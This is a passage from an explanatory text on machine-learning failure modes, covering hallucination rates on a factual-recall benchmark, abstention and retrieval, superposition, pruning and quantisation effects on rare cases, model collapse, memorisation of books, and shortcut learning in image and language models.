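This second cause is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues support it with an argument about incentives and a count of grading rules. Neither can show how much of the problem comes from grading. If much of it does, models from companies that care about different scores should differ in how often they guess.

### How much leading models differ

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, introduced a test of factual recall called AA-Omniscience. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't change it. When the test came out, all but three models gave more wrong answers than correct ones.

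The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. A model with a rate of 50% may therefore still be right most of the time. The table uses results for October 2026 from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The percentages of wrong and declined answers, and the percentage of correct answers for Claude Opus 5.5, are calculated from the published figures, and all are rounded.

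| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |

In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), although only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly.

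Claude Opus 5.5 gave many more correct answers than Gemini 4 Argon, but also about eight times as many wrong ones. The frequency of facts in the training data and the model's capacity may explain why Argon lacks so many of the answers, but not why it so rarely makes one up. A model's rate of false statements therefore can't be inferred from how much it has stored. Post-training is the most likely source of the difference, but the test can't confirm this because it measures only the models' behavior.

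Which model is more reliable depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported net scores of 42 for Argon and 43 for GPT-6 Astra on an earlier set of questions. Astra answered 63% correctly and about 19% incorrectly, while Argon answered 50% correctly and about 7.5% incorrectly. If each mistake lost 9 points instead of 1, Astra would score about −107 and Argon about −18. With no penalty, Astra would lead by 13 points.

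### Declining and looking things up

A model can learn to decline to answer only if its calculations differ between facts it has stored and facts it lacks, and they do, at least on average. If a model has stored a birthday, it should give that date a probability near 1. It hasn't stored Ada Brown's, so it gives every date a probability of about 1/365. *TailNLG* (2026) compared well-known subjects such as London with obscure ones such as the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel, and found that models were less certain when processing text about the obscure ones.

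Reinforcement learning can use this difference. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" scores 0, a guess at an unknown birthday loses 0.99 points on average. Training therefore makes "I don't know" more probable whenever the probabilities are spread out like this. This one rule covers every missing birthday, so it is a common pattern in the sense of the frequency argument, and it should take far less room than the birthdays themselves.

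A model trained this way no longer matches the frequencies of its pretraining text, so δ is large and the lower bound on errors no longer applies. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program could avoid hallucinating entirely by answering only from a list of questions and answers or a calculator, and replying "I don't know" to everything else, but it would not be very useful. Declining also loses correct answers. If a model's best guesses would be right on 30 of a hundred questions, declining all of them avoids 70 false answers but gives up 30 true ones.

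Retrieval avoids part of that problem. A program searches the web or a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, and the model answers from them. The birthday then has to be in the documents rather than the weights, and the network only needs the common skill of finding a date in a passage. Kandpal and others found that retrieval made accuracy depend less on how often a fact appeared in the training text. Kalai and Vempala note that looking facts up can help even if the database contains nothing beyond the training text, because it supplies facts that the weights have lost.

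Models also sometimes invent details when they summarise a document in their input. There is no statistical reason for these errors, since anyone with the document, including a second program, can check the summary and reject any claim the document doesn't support. OpenAI reported that it had reduced these hallucinations in GPT-4 by more than those that occur when the model relies on its weights alone. The problem is harder when a search finds nothing reliable, because the model must then rely on its own probabilities, and a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards guessing.

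## When are rare cases blurred, and when are they stored exactly?

The same language model may make up an obscure chemist's birthday and recite pages of a famous novel word for word. Rarity alone doesn't explain the difference, because image classifiers can store a single odd photograph, while small language models can fail to recall facts about a person who appears hundreds of times in their training text.

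### Three features in two dimensions

Each layer of a network outputs a list of numbers. The length of this list, its number of dimensions, limits how many features (properties of the input that the network represents and uses) the layer can keep separate. If there are more useful features than dimensions, the network can drop some or represent several with the same numbers. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this sharing, called superposition, in networks small enough to analyse in detail.

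Suppose a layer has two numbers to record whether a passage is about ships, chess or opera. It can give each topic a direction, a pair of numbers: (1, 0) for ships, (0, 1) for chess and (0, −1) for opera. The layer adds the pairs for the topics present. The next layer reads a topic back by multiplying this sum by the topic's pair, number by number, adding the two products and turning a negative result into zero.

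| Passage about | Stored numbers | Ships | Chess | Opera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Opera | (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ships and chess | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chess and opera | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The arrangement fails only when chess and opera occur together, because they cancel out and the network represents neither. If each topic turns up independently in 5% of passages, both turn up in 0.25% of them. In those passages both readings are off by 1, a total squared error of 2, so the average over all passages is 0.005. Dropping opera and always reporting its average of 0.05 would give an error of 0.0475, more than nine times as much. But if each topic turned up in half of all passages, sharing would give an error of 0.5 and dropping opera only 0.25.

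Rarity alone is no reason to drop a feature here. If chess appears in a share p of passages and opera in a share q, sharing adds an error of 2pq and dropping opera adds q(1 − q), so sharing is better whenever 2p is less than 1 − q. For a very rare topic, its partner only has to be absent slightly more than half the time. If no suitable partner is left, a rare feature is still the one that adds the least error when dropped.

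The three directions could also point 120 degrees apart. Any topic on its own would still read as 1, but two topics together would each read as 0.5, so the network would record them weakly instead of losing them.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored the four most important in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Sharing dimensions never helped in networks without the step that turns negative values into zero, because nothing filtered out the interference between features. Real networks have room for far more features, because the number of directions that are nearly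 at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats the remaining interference as the distortion that comes with the extra capacity.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Liu, Liu and Gore used a similar small network to connect superposition with scaling laws. When they discouraged features from sharing dimensions, the network kept the most frequent features and dropped the rest, and the loss depended on the total frequency of the dropped features, much as in Michaud and colleagues' theory. When they encouraged sharing, the network represented every feature and the loss came from the overlaps. The average squared overlap between random directions in m dimensions is 1/m, so doubling m roughly halved the loss for a wide range of feature frequencies. Frequent features still tended to get stronger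 representations than rare ones.

Language models represent more than fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions, so tokens have to share dimensions. In the open models that Liu and colleagues examined, loss fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. If they are right, widening a model mainly sharpens what it already represents rather than adding items it lacked. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that the supporting measurements concern the final layer, which turns internal numbers into token probabilities, and don't identify what makes the loss fall in the rest of the network. Pan and colleagues' small models failed on everyone below a certain frequency, which looks more like dropping rare items than blurring them.

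### What pruning removes

Developers often shrink networks so that they need less memory and computation to run. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, and quantisation rounds numbers to fewer digits. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 image classifiers on ImageNet at each of several levels of pruning. Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, and removing 90% lowered it to 72.6%. But at 90%, accuracy on 637 of the 1,000 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average, and the classes that did worse lost far more than the others gained.

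The most common answer among networks pruned by 90% differed from the most common answer among unpruned networks on about a tenth of the test images. These images were already difficult, as the unpruned networks classified only 40% of them correctly. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of affected and unaffected images. Of the affected images, 44% required telling apart very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with only 9% of the others. The participants also judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others, so some of the changed answers may be no worse.

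Spare capacity seems to protect against this damage. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, pruning 90% of the weights significantly affected two classes. Hooker and colleagues suspect that the remaining weights were still enough for such a simple task.

In a follow-up paper, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained a network to decide whether a celebrity in a photograph was blond. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%. Relative to its original value, the error rate rose by 8% for young men and 49% for older men. Blond men made up less than 1% of the training images, and blond women 14%. The share of men wrongly labelled blond rose by half, compared with 6% for women. The researchers conclude that compression preserves average performance by worsening performance on rare groups.

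The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. A man wrongly labelled blond isn't blond, so he doesn't belong to the rare group. Much of the harm to blond men was there before pruning, since the unpruned network already missed 63% of them. Pruning raised that rate by only 8%, while it raised the rate of missed blond women by 40%.

Recent results on language models also conflict. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) rounded the numbers that pass between the layers of four open models to four bits. Perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, rose by 6–16%, while accuracy on questions that the models had to answer from their weights fell by 10–23%. They roughly estimated how widely known each fact was by counting how many of the other three models could answer the question. Rounding destroyed 43–51% of the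 correct answers that no other model could give, compared with 6–9% of those that all the others could give in three of the models and 19% in the weakest. A model's confidence in an answer explained little of this pattern.

*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite with 11 compression methods and three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. On the PopQA questions, compressed models still did best on popular subjects, but they had lost a larger fraction of their correct answers on these than on obscure ones. When pruning removed half of the weights in a regular pattern, the share of their original accuracy that models kept was 23 to 40 percentage points higher on obscure subjects than overall. On a second set of questions, it was less consistent which subjects lost more.

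Guessing might explain part of the conflict. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions about popular subjects and 100 about obscure ones. In each group, it guesses 10 answers correctly from common patterns, such as a person's nationality from their name. It has also stored the answers to 40 other questions about popular subjects and 4 about obscure ones. If compression destroys half of the stored answers but none of the guesses, the model keeps 30 of 50 correct answers on popular subjects, or 60%, and 12 of 14 on obscure ones, or 86%. Wu and colleagues' scoring doesn't distinguish a correct guess from a stored fact, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

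### Models trained on the output of models

Blurring can accumulate when each model learns from text that an earlier model wrote. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe model collapse, in which models first lose the rare cases and may eventually produce output with hardly any variety.

Rare cases would disappear first even if every model learned perfectly. Suppose a model copies the word frequencies of its training text exactly and writes a new text of the same length, from which the next model learns. A word that occurred once in the original occurs once in the new text on average, but it has a 37% chance of not occurring at all. If it doesn't occur, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so no later model in the chain can produce it.

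| Occurrences in the original text | Gone after one generation | Gone after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 18% |
| 100 | practically never | practically never |

Real networks also introduce errors because they can't represent every distribution and training doesn't find the best weights. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text and then repeatedly on the output of the previous version. Performance on real text got worse, but only slightly when a random tenth of the original text was kept in each round. Later models increasingly produced text to which the first model assigned high probability, but they also produced some text that the first model would never have produced, so errors were accumulating as well.

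They generated the text with beam search, which probably made the narrowing worse because it looks for the most probable continuations and so favours common text. In a later experiment with the same model, *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) found that keeping only the samples to which the model gave the highest probability led to collapse, while keeping a random half did not.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that people don't delete the old web whenever a new model comes out. They trained several generations of small language models from scratch on children's stories. The loss rose with each generation when generated stories replaced the old ones, but stayed the same or fell when generated stories were added to the old ones.

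They also derived this difference mathematically for a chain of linear models. If each generation replaces the data, the errors add up like 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, without limit. If the data accumulate, each generation is a smaller part of the whole, and the errors add up at most like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds 1.65. If the growing data set is purely synthetic, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which rises slowly but without limit. Adding data helps in both cases, but the error is guaranteed to stay bounded only if the original data are kept.

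Rare details can disappear even when the average loss stays stable. In a test with face images, Gerstgrasser and colleagues' models kept major differences such as gender when the data accumulated, but no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, counted eight definitions of model collapse in the research literature, some of which conflict. They think synthetic text is unlikely to make future models useless, but they expect some rare cases to disappear and say that nobody knows how many. Recent experiments support both predictions. In another test in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, a small model that wrote letter by letter retained 4% of its original coverage of rare words after six generations of purely synthetic text. With 30% fresh human text in each generation, it retained 41%. The fresh text stopped the decline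 within two generations but didn't prevent a large loss at the start, when the model misspelled most rare words.

A similar split can occur between skills. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that training a model on accumulated synthetic mathematics exercises could strengthen the skills it was already good at and weaken those it had learned poorly. *Position* (2026), a paper on communities with little online text, points out that for small languages even ordinary sentences may be rare in the training data.

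### Why a single odd example can be worth storing

A network that always blurred rare cases would be less accurate than it could be. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Vitaly Feldman argued that when data have a long tail of rare cases, the best possible accuracy can require memorising single examples, even though some will turn out to be useless.

Suppose a collection of 10,000 labelled photographs contains many kinds of picture, such as penguins on ice or owls at night. Of these photographs, 2,000 are the only ones of their kind, and another 600 kinds appear exactly twice. If we remove a photograph at random, there is a 12% chance that it belongs to one of the pairs, which leaves exactly one photograph of its kind in the collection. By Turing's reasoning, about 12% of new photographs will be of a kind that the collection contains only once.

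A classifier that stores the labels of the 2,000 single photographs can get most of this 12% right if new pictures resemble the stored ones of the same kind. A classifier that ignored them as noise would have to rely on the common patterns. Some of the 2,000 will have wrong labels or belong to kinds that never come up again, but the classifier can't distinguish these from the useful ones. Storing a useless one does little harm if it affects only pictures very similar to it, so the best policy is to store them all.

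The argument depends on how the frequencies are distributed. If no kind appeared exactly twice, the estimate would be zero instead of 12%, and storing the single photographs would bring no expected gain.

Memorising an exception can also protect the common pattern. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* uses the example of a penguin, which is unlike other birds in many ways. Adjusting the general idea of a bird to include it might worsen predictions about other birds, and storing it separately avoids this. But exact storage can cause errors on similar cases. When researchers change a familiar brainteaser to make it much easier, models often give the memorised answer to the original.

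Feldman tested his argument with Chiyuan Zhang, who had led the study of random labels, in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They trained thousands of image classifiers, each on a random 70% of the training images. For each image, they compared how often networks trained with it and networks trained without it labelled it correctly. If 95% of the networks trained with an image labelled it correctly but only 10% of the others did, the networks must have memorised the label, since the other images don't reveal it. Many images had high scores on this measure, and leaving them out of training lowered accuracy on new images. For some test images, Feldman and Zhang traced the correct answer largely to one very similar-looking training image. The experiment supports Feldman's argument that networks memorise atypical examples and that doing so helps with new ones.

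### Novels in the weights

Language models also store long texts exactly. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper and others gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that the models would produce exactly the next 50. For Llama 3.1 70B, this probability was above one half for passages making up 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, but for only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel by Richard Kadrey. The researchers could also use the model to generate nearly all of the Harry Potter book from its opening words alone.

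Chance can't explain this. To produce a specific 50-token sequence half the time, a model has to give each token a probability of about 98.6% on average. At 2 bits per token, roughly the rate at which Chinchilla compressed Wikipedia, the probability of producing the whole sequence would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

Storing a whole novel takes little space. The first Harry Potter book has about 77,000 words, or roughly 100,000 tokens. If the model needs 2 bits per token to store what it can't predict from general patterns, the book takes up 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes. A network with 70 billion parameters and a capacity of 2 bits per parameter could hold about 700,000 such books if it held nothing else.

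Some of this recitation depends on parts of a network that ordinary prediction doesn't need. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removed attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, from several older models. When the researchers chose which heads to remove by their importance for a language task, the models recited fewer training passages, and GPT-2-XL still predicted the last word of a passage correctly about 61% of the time, as before. Removing heads at random cut that to 20%.

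Courts have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data. On 4 November 2025, the High Court in London ruled in Getty Images v Stability AI that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy", because its weights did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. A week later, the Munich Regional Court ruled in a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights society, that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics of nine songs. The Munich court reasoned that simple requests could retrieve the lyrics, and that copies stored as parameters were still copies. Both were first-instance rulings, under different laws.

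The factual findings are compatible, since a model's weights can contain some works and not others. Well-known lyrics are short and appear on many websites, while most photographs in a training set of billions appear only a few times. Image models can still store some pictures. In 2023, Carlini and others recovered about a hundred near-copies of training images from Stable Diffusion after trying the 350,000 most duplicated ones.

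### Repetition, surprise and free capacity

These cases fit a rule based on how often an item appears in training, how surprising it is given the patterns the network has already learned, and how much free capacity the network has.

When capacity is short, the ranking by f × b / c applies. For an exact passage, the bits saved per use (b) and the bits needed to store it (c) are about equal, because both measure the part of the passage that the network can't otherwise predict. The ranking therefore depends mainly on f, the number of repetitions. A passage that is twice as surprising takes twice the space but also saves twice as much per use.

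A network can reproduce a fully predictable passage, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, without storing it separately. During training, an odd example also changes the weights more each time it appears than a typical one does, because the gradient pushes up the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave it. The push is 0.01 for a token given 99% probability and 0.99 for one given 1%.

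The more free capacity a model has, the fewer times an item must occur before the model stores it. Even an example that occurs only once can be worth storing when there is plenty of capacity, as in the networks that fitted random labels. Hundreds of occurrences may not be enough in a model with little free capacity, such as Pan and colleagues' smallest models.

How often training uses an item matters, as well as how often the item occurs in the data. Hooker and colleagues trained their ImageNet classifiers on each image about 90 times, so even an image that occurs once in the data had about 90 chances to change the weights. A language model trained in a single pass over its text processes a unique sentence only once. This helps to explain why an image classifier stores Feldman's single photographs while a language model doesn't store an obscure birthday.

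*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated passages that appeared ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as passages that appeared once.

Two generations of Meta's models provide a rougher test. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce 42% of the Harry Potter novel, compared with 4.4% for Llama 1 65B. The models are similar in size, but Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and the Llama 3 models on 15 trillion, so Llama 3.1 should have reproduced less of the book if capacity were all that mattered. More copies or quotations of the book in the larger training set would explain the increase, but Meta hasn't published the data needed to check.

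Without that information, the rule is hard to test. Nobody can directly measure a large language model's free capacity, so people can attribute an unexpected copy to spare capacity, and an unexpected gap to a lack of it, after seeing the result. The rule also doesn't predict Wu and colleagues' finding that compression removed a larger fraction of the answers about popular subjects.

A fair test has to fix the number of repetitions before training. The *Hubble* project (2025) did this by inserting passages a set number of times into the training text of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The models memorised a passage better when it made up a larger share of the text, so the same number of repetitions had less effect in a larger collection. Timing, which the rule does not include, also mattered, because models could forget a passage from early in training if it did not appear again.

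## Why do models rely on proxies in their data?

A network may thoroughly learn the wrong pattern. If two features fit the training examples equally well, as the seedling's age and the number of photographs did, the loss can't show which one the network was meant to learn.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it does well on standard tests but fails under other conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network classified new pictures of this kind easily, but it did no better than guessing when position no longer matched shape, because it had learned to rely on position rather than shape. Counting white pixels would have worked too, since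 the moons were smaller.

Developers usually test a network on a random sample of the data held out from training. This can reveal that a network has only memorised its examples, but not that it relies on a proxy, because the proxy occurs with the intended feature in the test pictures just as it does in the training pictures. Developers can detect the proxy only by testing cases in which it and the intended feature lead to different answers.

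### Pneumonia and the hospital's mark

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a proxy of this kind in chest X-rays. They trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on X-rays from hospitals in Indiana. They scored it by the chance that it rates a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two original hospitals but 0.815 on those from Indiana.

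Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in the NIH ones (1.2%). A program that ignored the pictures and rated every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would have scored 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each hospital separately, so it couldn't use the hospital as a clue, it scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Much of its combined score of 0.931 seems to have come from telling the hospitals apart.

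A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of a typical NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital. A network could also tell X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without a mistake. The researchers later noticed that the two used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with light and dark reversed.

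A network can recognise the hospital without using that information to detect pneumonia. To test whether the network used it, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Score at these hospitals | Score in Indiana |
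|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal, knowing the hospital didn't help the network predict pneumonia, and it did about as well in Indiana as at the original hospitals. As the rates diverged, it scored higher at the original hospitals and lower in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, but the rise at the original hospitals is clear, and only the way cases were divided between the hospitals can explain it.

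### Two features and one gradient

The hospital was an easy clue, and gradient descent favours easy clues even when a better feature is available. A model with two weights, trained to tell cows from camels, shows why. Its first input is the animal's shape, +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and its second is the background, +3 for grass and −3 for sand. Every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, so either input alone is enough to distinguish them. The model multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results to get z, and gives "cow" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

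Both weights start at zero, which gives every photograph a probability of 50%. With the cross-entropy loss, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the size of its feature and to the model's error, which is 1 minus the probability of the right answer. With a step size of 0.2, the first step sets the shape weight to 0.1 and the background weight to 0.3. For a cow on grass, shape now adds 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 to the sum and the background adds 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. The background feature is three times as large as the shape feature but adds nine times as much, because its larger size first produces a larger weight and is then multiplied by that weight.

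The sum is now 1, so the model gives the right answer a probability of 73%, and the error has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27. After a hundred steps the error is about 0.005, and further steps change very little. The shape weight has reached 0.53. If the photographs had no background, it would have reached 2.9 in the same number of steps. Given a cow on sand, the trained model adds 0.53 for the shape and subtracts 4.77 for the background, so it gives "camel" a probability of 99%.

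In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) study this effect in general. They define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in a simplified network with two overlapping features of unequal strength. They also discuss a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network that has learned to read the arrows predicts every move in the book, so training doesn't push it to learn chess, even though the book contains the information it would need.

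In one experiment, a network had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. The digits' colour agreed with the label for 80–90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. The network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on the test, while a network trained on grey digits scored 73.0%. Starvation is only part of the reason the network relied on colour. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, and using colour gave a lower loss.

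Their remedy adds a penalty for large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming very confident based on colour alone. With the penalty, the test score rose to 68.4%, although they used the test images to choose the settings. The network still learned the colour, but it also learned the shapes.

### Availability and predictivity

The strengths of 3 and 1 in the cow example were arbitrary. In a real photograph, a feature's strength depends on how easily the network can extract it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls this availability, and distinguishes it from predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label. In one test, the intended feature predicted the label correctly for 90% of the examples and the proxy for 85%, but the proxy's signal was 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the proxy more than the best possible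 classifier would, and adding layers increased this bias.

An object's size in the picture can have the same effect. When the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the label, a classifier relied too much on the larger shape, even if it was the less reliable one. Hermann and colleagues also used photographs of land and water birds in which the background usually matched the bird. As they made the background a better guide to the label, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much further than it would for an ideal classifier. Accuracy partly recovered when they enlarged the bird, covered parts of the background or removed the background's colour.

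Linear models, however, showed almost no such bias. In Hermann and colleagues' data, the two features often predicted different labels, and these conflicting examples can correct a linear model's early preference for the stronger signal. The cow example is also linear, but its two features always predicted the same label, so it had no conflicting examples. With just one layer of non-linear units, the bias remained despite the conflicting examples. The cow example therefore explains how a model comes to prefer a proxy early in training, but not fully why deep networks fail to correct that preference.

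Availability and predictivity are also hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a proxy's measured availability rises as its correlation with the intended label increases.

### A short rule and a list of exceptions

A model can also rely on a proxy because it gives a shorter description of the training labels. Suppose a rule about grass takes 100 bits to write down and is right for 99% of the photographs, while a rule about the animal's shape takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the grass rule's mistakes takes about 0.08 bits per photograph, or roughly 8 bits per mistake. For 5,000 photographs, the grass rule and its corrections take about 504 bits, roughly half as many as the shape rule.

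The shape rule becomes the shorter description at about 11,000 photographs, including about 110 exceptions. If exceptions are a tenth as common, this happens at about 79,000 photographs, including 79 exceptions. In both cases, it takes roughly a hundred exceptions to make the intended rule worthwhile, and the number of ordinary photographs hardly matters.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether networks switch rules at the amount of data such a calculation predicts. Their networks had to tell low digits from high ones, with colour as the proxy. They estimated the length of each rule from how quickly a network learned that rule's feature in isolation, calculated the amount of data at which a different rule would give the shorter description, and trained new networks on different amounts of data. Across all their settings, the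 predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This strongly supports the compression account, though only for small artificial tasks with features that are easy to separate.

The calculation also predicted a switch in the other direction. Some images carried a watermark that revealed their source. Knowing the source allowed better predictions than shape alone, but a network had to memorise many watermarks to identify it. With little data, the improvement in predictions was too small to justify the space needed to store them. Reliance on shape peaked at intermediate amounts of data. With more data, the networks relied on the watermarks instead, which would be useless for images from a new source. A preference for simple functions can therefore keep a network from using a complicated proxy, even though it also leads networks to use simple ones.

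A network with spare capacity can keep relying on a proxy more easily, because it can memorise the exceptions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, 2020) trained networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. They gave rare groups, such as blond men, extra weight in the loss. The narrowest network had an error of 25.6% on its worst group. The widest networks fitted every training photograph. On new photographs, their average error was lower than the narrowest network's, but their error on the worst group was over 60%.

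Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large networks tend to learn the solution that requires the least memorisation. If the animal's shape is unclear in 300 photographs but only 100 cows stand on sand, a network that uses the background has 100 cases to memorise instead of 300. In their simulations, larger models did worse on the rare groups only when the proxy was common enough and clear enough compared with the intended feature.

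*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) isolated the role of memorisation in a linear model much like the one for cows and camels. The proxy was five times as strong as the intended feature and matched the label in 90% of the training examples. The model learned the proxy first, then moved to the intended feature to get the remaining 10% right. But when each example also contained random details that identified it, the model kept the proxy and memorised the exceptions. Its training loss reached zero, leaving no error for it to correct by learning the intended feature. Bayat and colleagues compare this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which kept the Earth at the centre by adding an extra circle for each planet that didn't fit.

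A model can keep a useful rule, such as that birds fly, by memorising penguins as an exception. It can keep a bad rule in the same way, for example by recognising cows from the grass around them and memorising the one cow on sand. The score on the training examples doesn't show which kind of rule the model has learned.

Reliance on proxies is closely connected with the loss of rare cases, because the examples that contradict a good proxy are rare and the network learns from them late. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for frequent features slowing down the learning of infrequent ones. In Pezeshki and colleagues' tests on the celebrity photographs, an ordinary network was right for 94.6% of all pictures but only 40.4% of those of blond men, the rarest group. The penalty on large outputs raised accuracy for blond men to 83.2% and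 lowered overall accuracy to 91.6%.

But a strong proxy doesn't always prevent a network from learning the intended rule. In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), models had to determine whether the sum of a list of whole numbers was odd or even, and could often get the answer from whether the largest number was odd or even. Raising the share of examples in which this shortcut worked from 50% to 90% made models with enough capacity considerably more likely to learn the real rule. The paper's hypothesis is that the shortcut quickly reduces the loss on ordinary examples to almost zero, so their gradients vanish and the remaining gradient comes mostly from the exceptions. On this account, starvation helps the network learn the intended feature. It isn't clear when a network will use those gradients to learn the rule and when it will memorise the exceptions instead.

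### Proxies in language models

Text contains proxies too, and some of them have little to do with meaning. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied sentence patterns, defined as sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun, verb. If questions about countries usually follow one pattern, a model can learn to answer with a country whenever a question has that pattern. In their example, a model answered "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless sentence with the same pattern.

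To measure this, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on facts from Wikipedia, using one sentence pattern for each kind of fact. They then asked about the same facts using the original pattern, the original pattern with key words replaced by their opposites, and a pattern from another kind of fact. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model size | Original pattern | Opposite words, same pattern | Pattern from another subject |
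|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 90% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 40% |

Reversing a sentence's meaning hardly affected accuracy, while changing its pattern roughly halved it, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. Nonsense sentences like the one about Paris drew correct answers less often, only 13–24% of the time even in the right pattern. Shaib and colleagues had deliberately kept the wording neutral, so the pattern was one of the few clues to which kind of fact a sentence was about. The experiment shows that models can learn to rely heavily on such a link, but not how often models learn it from ordinary text.

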